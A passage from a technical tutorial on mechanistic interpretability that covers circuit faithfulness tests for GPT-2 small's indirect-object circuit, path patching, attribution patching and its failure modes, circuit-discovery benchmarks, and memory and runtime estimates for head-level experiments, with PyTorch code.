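Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers to check whether they had missed similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers off. From the heads not already in another class, they chose the eight with the largest direct effect, using a 2% cutoff that they call arbitrary.

The label "backup name mover" fits some of these heads better than others. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 also can't respond to the loss of a name mover, because none of the three name movers is in an earlier layer. Any change in their measured effect must come from the later MLPs or the final normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues therefore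 left these two heads out of their test of self-repair.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages and measured the logit difference that remained. They computed the averages separately for each template and position, using sentences with three unrelated names. The averages therefore kept the grammar but not the repeated name. Heads in the circuit kept their own outputs only at the positions where they are supposed to act. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit.

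**Faithfulness** requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still omit a mechanism that the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough, finding one of them gives a perfect faithfulness score. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the researcher removes the same heads $K$ from both:

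$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Removing the one known circuit leaves nothing of $C$, while the full model still works, so the test shows that half is missing. With 26 heads, there are too many subsets to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, adding one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. One of the sets it found was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. These sets mix several classes, so they reveal little about what is missing.

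**Minimality** requires every head $v$ to matter in at least one situation, that is, for some set $K$ of other heads that are already off:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. With the other three induction heads off, removing 5.5 lowered it from 2.12 to 0.97. Removing 9.0 or 11.9, the weakest backups, lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is easy to pass, since the researcher may choose $K$, the set of heads already off, and either an increase or a decrease counts. For example, the name mover 9.6 passes because removing it with 9.9 and 10.0 already off raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

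Faithfulness alone proves little, as a comparison with a smaller circuit shows. Wang and colleagues left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less distinct duplicate-token and induction heads, leaving 13 of the 26 heads. The smaller circuit's gap to the full model was only 0.1, less than the gap for all 26. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes, but under the greedy search both circuits did about equally badly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits both being faithful, and strong non-uniqueness as the case where they also share few connections. Because the 13 heads are a subset of the 26, this is at most the weaker kind.

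The circuit also helped predict which inputs would cause errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it fail more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the model rank the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about the giver instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

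All of these tests left the MLPs intact. Replacing the first MLP's output with its average reversed the sign of the logit difference, as did replacing the outputs of all the other MLPs together, so the 26 heads don't do the task alone.

### Testing connections instead of heads

The account above describes connections between heads, but the faithfulness test removes whole heads. It leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those the account doesn't mention.

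Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a two-layer network that computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. It has four paths: through both layers, through either one alone, and through neither. Giving each occurrence of $x$ its own copy makes it possible to feed one path a different input without affecting the others:

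$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. The researcher runs those paths on the original text and all other paths on a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. The hypothesis explains 100% of the behavior if the output never changes, and 0% if it does no better than a hypothesis that no path matters.

They tried this on induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, using ordinary web text. The standard account says that an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key only on the previous-token head. This explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Much of the shortfall came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position, which add information about the current token. Including these paths raised the share to 49%. The standard mechanism is real, but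 it leaves out most of what the heads do, even in a model this small.

The measure is strict because it counts the change in loss on every token, whether the loss rises or falls. Averaging the losses first would let increases and decreases cancel, which could make a poor hypothesis look good.

### How far the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) took Wang and colleagues' circuit as given and changed only how they tested it.

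| Change to the original test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| remove connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| replace with values from one other prompt instead of an average | lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| ablate at every token position | lower |
| use more prompts to compute the average | higher |
| compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

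Removing connections at the specified positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim, and doing so gave a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the connections outside the circuit work against the right answer on balance. The original score of 87% had suggested that the circuit was missing something helpful.

The order of averaging matters because, as in a patching sweep, dividing by a small logit difference can give a very large percentage. Some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Even among the middle half of the prompts, scores varied by up to 50 percentage points, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

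The circuit also consistently recovered more when the first clause named the giver first ("John and Mary … John", called BABA) than when it named the other person first ("Mary and John … John", called ABBA).

Miller and colleagues argue that more than one of these tests can be right, because the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Averages taken over sentences with other names keep the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when another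 input's values are swapped in, since that leaves the information intact.

This defence works for the choice of replacement value, but less well for the order of averaging or the number of prompts averaged, because these don't correspond to different tasks. The only remedy for those is to state the procedure exactly and report the spread across prompts. Miller and colleagues also say that a researcher who specifies a circuit as connections should test it by removing connections.

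### Re-examinations in 2026

The circuit has become a standard reference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes the task as the most replicated in work on finding circuits, and compares the heads selected by six automatic methods with the original classes. Miller and colleagues' results call for caution in this comparison, because a method that uses a different kind of ablation may select different heads from those on the 2022 list without being wrong.

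Automatic methods also have trouble finding a compact circuit for this task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits for GPT-2 small still had unfaithfulness scores above 0.2 with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total. Circuits for the paper's other two tasks could score below 0.2.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests how well circuits transfer between sentence types. A circuit found on ABBA sentences had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA, and one found on BABA sentences had −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. Both circuits did better on BABA, in line with what Miller and colleagues saw, even though one was found on ABBA. These circuits contain only 5% of the connections and none of the scores is good, so the result may reflect the search method more than the model.

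The size of a circuit depends on the faithfulness it has to reach, so a claim that one model has a simpler circuit than another needs to specify the threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary fine-tuned model with an adversarially trained one on this task. Both models need the same number of connections to reach 85% faithfulness, but the adversarially trained model needs far fewer to reach 90% or 95%.

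*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the task, with a threshold of 0.9. GPT-2 small needs three heads, and its best pair reaches only 0.466. Five models with the same architecture, trained by a Stanford project from different random seeds, each need two, and in each model only one pair is enough. The three heads in GPT-2 small don't contradict Wang and colleagues' 26, since a sufficient set needn't contain every head that takes part. But the difference between GPT-2 small and the other five models is a reason not to assume that its circuit is how models of this size generally do the task.

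### Reader and writer heads

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied a simpler path test to a newer small model. They studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. A question is a flip if the model answers it correctly without the cue but chooses the suggested option with the cue.

In Gemma-2-2b, they patched heads in layers 13 to 18 one at a time, replacing each head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the cue. They then divided the important heads into four readers (13.2, 13.6, 14.2 and 18.6) and three writers (15.7, 16.4 and 17.3). A reader's strongest attention usually goes to the letter of the suggested option. A writer's strongest attention usually goes elsewhere, and patching it reverses many flips. Patching all seven heads reversed 80% of the flips that they hadn't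 used to select the heads.

The names suggest that readers pick up the cue and pass it to the writers, which change the answer. To test this, Gupta and colleagues patched the three early readers twice, first letting the rest of the model change in response, then freezing the writers at their values from the cued prompt. Freezing the writers blocks the route through them instead of isolating it, and needs no fourth run. They repeated the test with three random heads from the same layers.

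| Heads patched | Flips reversed, of 76 | Flips reversed with the writers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| three early readers | 17 | 1 |
| three random heads | 10 | 3 |

Nearly all of the readers' effect passes through the writers. But most of the random heads' effect does too, so the writers receive information from many heads in these layers, and the readers have no special connection to the writers. The readers' advantage of 17 flips to 10 is also modest, given that the comparison uses only one random set. Head 18.6, which the study treats as the model's main reader, can't feed the writers because it comes after them.

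The reader label can also mislead, since the suggested letter appears in the list of options too and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. Even with no cue in the prompt, the readers in two larger models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, attended most strongly to a given letter on 22 to 47% of the questions that the model answered with that letter. The figure was 4% when the model answered correctly with another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat this measure as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions.

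#### Turning attention to the cue up or down

One of those interventions changes how much the whole model attends to the cue by adding $\ln \lambda$ to the attention score between each later position and each cue token, in every head of every layer. This multiplies the cue's unnormalized weights by $\lambda$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the cue has 40% of a head's attention and $\lambda$ is 0.1, its new share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 6%. A researcher can add this term to the causal mask instead of hooking individual heads.

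On 80 questions with a wrong cue, Gemma-2-2b chose the suggested option 84% of the time. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ lowered this to 31%, compared with 14% when there was no cue. On 60 other questions with a correct cue, the same setting lowered accuracy from 98% to 67%, and fully masking the cue lowered it to 57%. The intervention therefore removes about three quarters of the cue's influence whether the cue is right or wrong, but it requires knowing which tokens are the cue.

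Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B have public checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and cues influence the models more after that stage. Scaling attention to the cue in the six layers below the first reader moved one checkpoint's response 75 to 99% of the way to the other's. Scaling it only at the three readers moved OLMo's response about 36% of the way and Tulu's not at all, although the readers' attention changed as intended. In Tulu at least, the readers' attention to the cue doesn't seem to control how strongly the model follows it.

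Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b and only with suggested answers, although the study covers six model families and several kinds of cue. Freezing the writers' whole outputs doesn't show whether the readers affect the writers' queries, keys or values, but Wang and colleagues' method would. The multiple-choice result also doesn't extend far to free-form answers. When Gemma-2-2b answered open questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of flips, compared with 1.3 to 7.1% for random sets of heads.

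## Estimating patching effects from gradients

Testing every head takes one run per head, and testing connections between heads takes far more runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* (2023), estimates all these effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation inside the model. The estimates are usually good enough to choose which heads to patch, but they can miss important ones.

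### The first-order estimate

Let $m(z)$ be the logit difference in the corrupted run when one head's output is set to $z$ and all later layers recompute. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives the estimate in two lines:

$$m(z_{\text{clean}}) \approx m(z_{\text{corr}}) + (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla m(z_{\text{corr}})$$

$$\text{patched} - \text{corrupted} \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla m(z_{\text{corr}})$$

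The dot product multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and sums the results over the head's output. Dividing this sum by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives an estimate of the normalised effect.

For example, take a head of size 2 whose output $z$ gives a logit difference of $m(z) = -3 + 2z_1 + z_1 z_2$. The logit difference is −1 at the corrupted output (1, 0) and 3 at the clean output (2, 1), so a real patch adds 4. The gradient is $(2 + z_2,\; z_1)$, or (2, 1) at the corrupted output, so the estimate is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The estimate is 1 too low because each partial derivative holds the other entry fixed, while the term $z_1 z_2$ depends on both.

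The clean run gives $z_{\text{clean}}$ for every head, and the corrupted run gives $z_{\text{corr}}$. A backward pass from the logit difference then computes the gradient for every activation. Each gradient already accounts for how later layers respond to a change in the activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all the heads. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation.

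The following code continues the earlier sweep, which left the clean head outputs in `cache`.

```python
zs = []

def keep(module, args):
    zs.append(args[0])

handles = [p.register_forward_pre_hook(keep) for p in projs]
logits = model(**corrupt).logits[0, -1]        # no torch.no_grad() here
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
grads = torch.autograd.grad(logits[mary] - logits[john], zs)

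estimate = torch.zeros(12, 12)
for layer, (z, g) in enumerate(zip(zs, grads)):
    product = (cache[layer] - z.detach()) * g  # prompt, position, 768
    estimate[layer] = product.reshape(-1, 12, 64).sum((0, 2))
estimate /= ld_clean - ld_corrupt
```

A scatter plot of `estimate` against `effect` from the sweep shows how reliable the method is on this pair. Before the sum, `product` also contains a separate estimate for each position, which requires no extra computation. Estimates for noising use the gradient from the clean run and the change from clean to corrupted.

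Nanda also describes a variant that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and reverses the sign to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. Without a corrupted prompt as a control, it also picks up heads that help the model predict that some name comes next.

### Scoring connections between heads

The same runs can score connections. If head $u$ writes $o_u = z^u W_O^u$ to the residual stream, its estimated effect through one input $v$ of a later head is

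$$(o_u^{\text{clean}} - o_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot g_v$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, counting only what enters through $v$. For a query, $g_v$ is the query's gradient multiplied by $W_Q^\top$, apart from the normalisation before the layer, which Nanda treats as a fixed factor.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call this edge attribution patching. They explain that one backward pass is enough because the input to $v$ is the sum of all earlier outputs, so all connections ending at $v$ share the same gradient. A matrix multiplication can then score every sender against every receiver.

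*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The count includes connections involving the embeddings, MLPs and logits, but 28,512 of them run from a head to the query, key or value of a later head. Testing all of these head-to-head connections with path patching, at two runs each, would take about 57,000 runs per prompt pair. Wang and colleagues define a connection slightly differently, because they let the MLPs recompute, whereas this count treats a route through an MLP as two connections.

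On the indirect-object task, Nanda's scores recovered some of the known links. S-inhibition head 8.6 depended strongly, through its values, on two induction heads and duplicate-token head 3.0, and it affected the name movers through their queries.

Syed and colleagues compared the method with ACDC, an automatic search that tests connections by real patching and removes those with little effect. They used three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand, and the gradient method recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of them. Its estimates were inaccurate on the one task where they checked them, completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large. The method may have ranked the important connections near the top without measuring their effects accurately. Syed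 and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

### Where the estimate fails

**Saturated attention** is the main problem for queries and keys. Suppose a name mover splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" minus that for "John" is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. Its weight on "Mary" rises from about 0.002 to 0.998. But at −6 the weight changes by only 0.0025 per unit of score, so the gradient predicts a rise of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared estimated and real rankings in Pythia-12B. Many of the important components that the estimate ranked too low were queries and keys that shifted attention a lot.

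The gradient can also overestimate an effect. From a score difference of 0, it predicts a rise of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, although the weight can rise by at most 0.5. Overestimates do less harm because a real patch will reveal them, while a head that the estimate ranks low may never get a real patch.

**Cancelling effects** can also make the estimate miss a head. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.8 through later heads that oppose it, its total effect is 0.2. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 25% gives 1 − 1 = 0. Copy suppression produces this kind of opposition, so the problem is likely to arise on the indirect-object task.

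**Large changes** take the model too far from the point where the gradient applies. Nanda found that the method worked badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, partly because of normalisation. Suppose the stream at one position is (−1, 0) in the corrupted run and (1, 0) in the clean run, and the logit difference is the first entry after dividing by the vector's length. A real patch raises the logit difference by 2, from −1 to 1. But a small step along (−1, 0) changes only the length, which the division removes, and a small sideways step barely changes the first entry. The gradient is zero, so the estimate is too. Holding the length fixed at 1, as Nanda suggests, gives the correct answer of 2. As in direct logit attribution, normalisation causes much smaller errors for a single head.

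Prompts that differ in many ways also tend to produce large changes. When Kramár and colleagues used two unrelated passages of text as the pair, the method worked only somewhat less well. They call this tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on a carefully matched pair.

Kullback–Leibler divergence causes a different failure in noising. The gradient comes from the clean run, whose divergence from itself is zero. Because zero is the minimum, every gradient is also zero, and so is every head's score. Denoising avoids this because its gradient comes from the corrupted run, which differs from the clean one.

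### Repairs and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues combined two repairs in a method called AtP\*. One recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For the query at position $i$, this gives

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{j \le i} (A_{ij}^{\text{patched}} - A_{ij})\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

In the name-mover example, the change in weight is then 0.995, the true value, instead of 0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The method requires eager attention, and it doesn't correct the estimate for an earlier head's $z$, because that estimate still depends on the gradients of every later softmax.

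The other repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer with the opposing heads, the head in the earlier example scores 1 instead of 0. Kramár and colleagues found GradDrop less useful on a large set of prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

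Hanna and colleagues instead average the gradient at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. In the denoising direction, with $x$ for the token embeddings and $K$ steps, their estimate is

$$(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla m \Big|_{\,x_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{K}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})}$$

The method averages gradients over five steps, which takes about five times as much computation as using a single gradient. In the name-mover example, five steps between scores of −6 and 6 would predict a rise of 0.98, very close to the real one. Averaging also makes Kullback–Leibler divergence usable for noising, because the gradient is not zero at the intermediate points. However, intermediate inputs such as a blend of "Mary" and "John" did not occur in the model's training. Syed and colleagues suspected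 that such blends explained the outliers they examined, all of which involved connections from the embeddings.

Another variant blends the activations of each layer instead of the embeddings, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. The table compares the computation required for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Patch every head | 146 forward |
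| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Recomputing the softmax | fewer than 2 forward in addition |
| GradDrop | 12 backward in addition |
| Integrated gradients over embeddings, 5 steps | about 5 times attribution patching |
| Integrated gradients over activations, 5 steps | about 60 forward and 60 backward |

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the last method requires the compute of about 180 forward passes, more than patching all 144 heads. In GPT-2 small, it therefore makes sense only for scoring connections or separate positions.

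### Agreement with real patching

Nanda originally compared estimated and real patching effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and they agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights. Hanna and colleagues tested connections in the same model on six tasks. With integrated gradients, the correlation between estimated and real effects was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than with a single gradient. Integrated gradients didn't consistently reduce the total error, though. They mainly did better at identifying the top 50 or so connections.

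This had a large effect on some circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the single-gradient method needed 1,000 connections before its circuit worked at all, partly because it missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On the indirect-object task, the circuits that both gradient methods found using the logit difference levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by real patching exceeded 0.8.

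#### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for circuit-finding methods. It covers four models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B) and four tasks (identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions). GPT-2 small is tested only on indirect objects because it can hardly do the other tasks.

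For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and measure the share of the model's logit difference each one recovers. One of their two scores is the area between the curve of this share against circuit size and a perfect share of 1, so 0 is best. The table shows this score for the three smaller models.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Indirect object, Gemma-2-2b | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2b |
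|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.36 | not run |
| Connections, single gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Connections, integrated over embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Connections, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Whole heads and MLPs, single gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
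| Whole heads and MLPs, integrated | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Integrated gradients over embeddings did best on average across the benchmark, but the single gradient was often about as good. The single gradient was clearly worse on indirect objects in Qwen and slightly better on the harder science questions in Llama. Real patching was best in GPT-2 small but poor in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest the poor result may be because they had time to run patching on only a few examples. They add that testing connections one at a time, as the gradient methods also do, may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

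The benchmark counts every connection that leaves an included head toward the circuit's size, so circuits made of whole heads are large by definition. Their weak scores therefore don't show that gradient estimates are inaccurate for heads.

The score is also a poor measure of very small circuits, because it is an area taken over the share of connections in the circuit. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained 1% of the connections would score only about 0.01 lower. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1 to 2% of the connections, so a difference of 0.01 in the table isn't a good reason to choose one method over another for a compact circuit.

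### How much the results vary

A gradient-based ranking is the same every time for the same prompts, but it can change considerably with different ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reran edge attribution patching on the indirect-object task, varying only the names, and found that the method was sensitive to them, even though names should make no difference to the mechanism. ACDC, which uses real patching, can also be unstable. Its circuits changed substantially with the order in which it tested the heads within a layer.

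Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for the source of this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They randomly resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. They also changed the wording, the corruption, the averaging method and the gradient method. Nearly all of these changes produced quite different circuits, and no method was consistently the most stable.

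Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and the effects varied widely between prompts. Gradient estimates add their own error, and choosing a circuit magnifies both the variation and the error. With a cutoff of 0.100, for instance, a connection that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second. Scores are therefore more informative than a list of selected heads.

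Mixing sentence templates may cause some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different templates activate different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, so it searches each template separately. The circuits it then found with CEAP, a modified gradient method, overlapped between resamples at least as much as those from integrated gradients and were no less faithful.

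A single gradient seems riskier in some larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports how well circuits found on some inputs transfer to others. For the single-gradient method, transfer efficiency was 61.7% in Pythia-410M and 16.7% in Pythia-1.4B. The paper attributes the drop to the instability of single gradients in deeper networks, but both models have 24 layers, so depth can't explain the difference. Component size also matters. In *CircuitKIT*, the single gradient did noticeably worse than integrated gradients when the search selected individual neurons.

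One response is to filter out components whose contributions are unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering in this way was particularly effective in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

### Screening, then patching

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to find candidates for real patching, and the later evidence supports using it that way. For heads, the procedure is:

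1. Compute the estimates on many prompt pairs and save each head's score for each pair. Rank the heads by their average absolute score, so that a head that raises the logit difference on half the pairs and lowers it on the rest doesn't average out to zero.
2. Resample the pairs and average again to see which heads stay near the top. With the scores saved, this needs no further runs of the model.
3. Patch the leading heads for real, on prompt pairs that played no part in the ranking, and report those effects instead of the estimates.
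4. Patch random groups of the remaining heads. A large effect means that the ranking missed something. Kramár and colleagues use repeated random groups to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component they missed.

The last step matters because actually patching the top-ranked heads can remove false positives but can't find heads left off the list. Two missed heads with opposite effects can still go undetected if they cancel within a group, so the groups should vary.

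For a short prompt and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, patching every head is simpler than estimating the effects first. Screening with gradient estimates becomes more useful when the researcher wants separate results for each position or connection, or has a larger model. Qwen3-0.6B has 448 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 44,800 runs. Screening saves time but uses more memory, because a backward pass needs activations from every layer, whereas a forward-only sweep can discard most of them as it goes.

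## Running head-level experiments on modest hardware

A researcher can predict with a few multiplications whether an experiment on heads will fit on a laptop or a free cloud GPU. Memory has to hold the model's weights and any saved activations, while the running time depends on the number of heads, positions and prompts.

### Memory for weights and activations

Each parameter takes 4 bytes at 32-bit precision and 2 bytes at 16-bit. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its weights take about 0.5 GB at 32-bit precision or 0.25 GB at 16-bit. Gemma-2-2b has about 2.6 billion parameters, which take 10.5 GB or 5.2 GB. A model with 3 billion parameters would need 12 GB or 6 GB.

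The memory needed to save activations depends on the prompt length $n$. Saving all the head outputs of GPT-2 small on a 1,024-token prompt takes 144 heads × 64 numbers × 1,024 positions × 4 bytes, or about 38 MB. The table compares this with other things a researcher might save from one prompt.

| Saved | Count of numbers | GPT-2 small, 14 tokens, 32 bits | GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens, 32 bits | Gemma-2-2b, 1,024 tokens, 16 bits |
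|---|---|---|---|---|
| All head outputs $z$ | heads × head size × $n$ | 0.5 MB | 38 MB | 109 MB |
| All per-head contributions after the output projection | heads × width × $n$ | 6.2 MB | 453 MB | 981 MB |
| All attention weights | heads × $n^2$ | 0.1 MB | 604 MB | 436 MB |
| Logits at every position | vocabulary × $n$ | 2.8 MB | 206 MB | 524 MB |

Attention weights take the least memory of any item for the 14-token running example and the most for GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens, because their size grows with the square of the prompt length. They take more memory than head outputs once the number of tokens in the prompt exceeds the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

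Per-head contributions take 12 times as much memory as head outputs in GPT-2 small but contain no extra information. Multiplying a head's saved output $z$ by its block of the output projection gives its contribution when needed.

The logits are easy to overlook when estimating memory use because no hook saves them. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so the 32-bit logits for a 1,024-token prompt take 1,024 × 256,000 × 4 bytes, or about 1 GB. An experiment that measures the logit difference between two tokens at the last position uses only two of the 262 million logits.

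### Time for a sweep

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 500 prompts takes 72,000 prompt runs, plus 1,000 for the clean and corrupted baselines. Patching each position separately multiplies the 72,000 by the number of positions. In the running example, patching can have an effect at only five positions, so this takes 360,000 runs. With 100-token prompts whose clean and corrupted versions differ from the first token, it would take 7.2 million.

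A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The table applies this rule to 500 prompts of 14 tokens each. The two speeds are assumed round numbers, the slower for a laptop processor and the faster for a modest GPU with large batches.

| Sweep | Prompt runs | Operations | At 100 billion per second | At 5 trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, every head | 72,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |
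| GPT-2 small, every head at 5 positions | 360,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| Gemma-2-2b, every head | 104,000 | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ | 21 hours | 25 minutes |

Timing ten runs on the actual machine gives a better estimate than calculating from the GPU's full speed. Small models on short prompts often run well below that speed because starting each operation takes longer than the arithmetic. If one call takes 10 milliseconds for this reason, 72,000 separate calls take 12 minutes instead of the 50 seconds calculated from full speed.

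TransformerLens' *Tests — AGENTS.md*, a guide to writing tests for the library, describes GPT-2 small as slow on the project's CPU-only test machines and recommends smaller models, such as one with a million parameters trained on children's stories.

### Ways to save memory and time

A researcher who knows in advance what the analysis needs can save only that data without losing anything useful. The sweep code for GPT-2 small saves only the inputs of the output projections. A full TransformerLens cache of a 1,024-token prompt also includes the attention scores and attention weights, which together take up about 1.2 GB. The drawback of saving less is that a new question may require rerunning everything.

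Saving a slice of a tensor can also keep the whole tensor in memory. `logits[0, -1]` is a view of the full logits tensor, so a list of 500 such slices keeps all 500 full tensors. For Gemma-2-2b with 14-token prompts at 32 bits, that takes about 7 GB, compared with 0.5 GB for the slices alone. Adding `.clone()` copies the slice and lets PyTorch free the full tensor.

**Moving a cache to main memory** with `.cpu()` frees space on the GPU, but each patch must then copy the values back. If the model already runs on the CPU, `.cpu()` returns the original tensor, not a copy, so a later in-place edit can change the saved values. Moving the cache saves no memory on Apple laptops because, as Hugging Face's *Apple Silicon* explains, their CPU and GPU share unified memory.

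**Computing logits only at the last position** saves memory and time. Many Hugging Face models, including Gemma 2 and Qwen3, support this with `logits_to_keep=1`. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix has 39 million of the 124 million parameters, so skipping it at the first 13 positions of a 14-token prompt would avoid about 29% of the arithmetic. However, the experiment then can't measure loss on the rest of the text, which is one of the main checks for side effects.

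**Batching** reduces the number of calls. A researcher can test all 12 heads of a layer at once by copying the corrupted prompt 12 times and patching a different head in each copy. This code replaces the double loop in the earlier sweep:

```python
batch = {name: t.repeat(12, 1) for name, t in corrupt.items()}

def patch_rows(layer):
    def hook(module, args):
        z = args[0].clone()
        for head in range(12):                 # row 0 tests head 0, and so on
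            part = slice(64 * head, 64 * head + 64)
            z[head, :, part] = cache[layer][0, :, part]
        return (z,)
    return hook

for layer in range(12):
    handle = projs[layer].register_forward_pre_hook(patch_rows(layer))
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**batch).logits[:, -1]
    handle.remove()
    patched = logits[:, mary] - logits[:, john]
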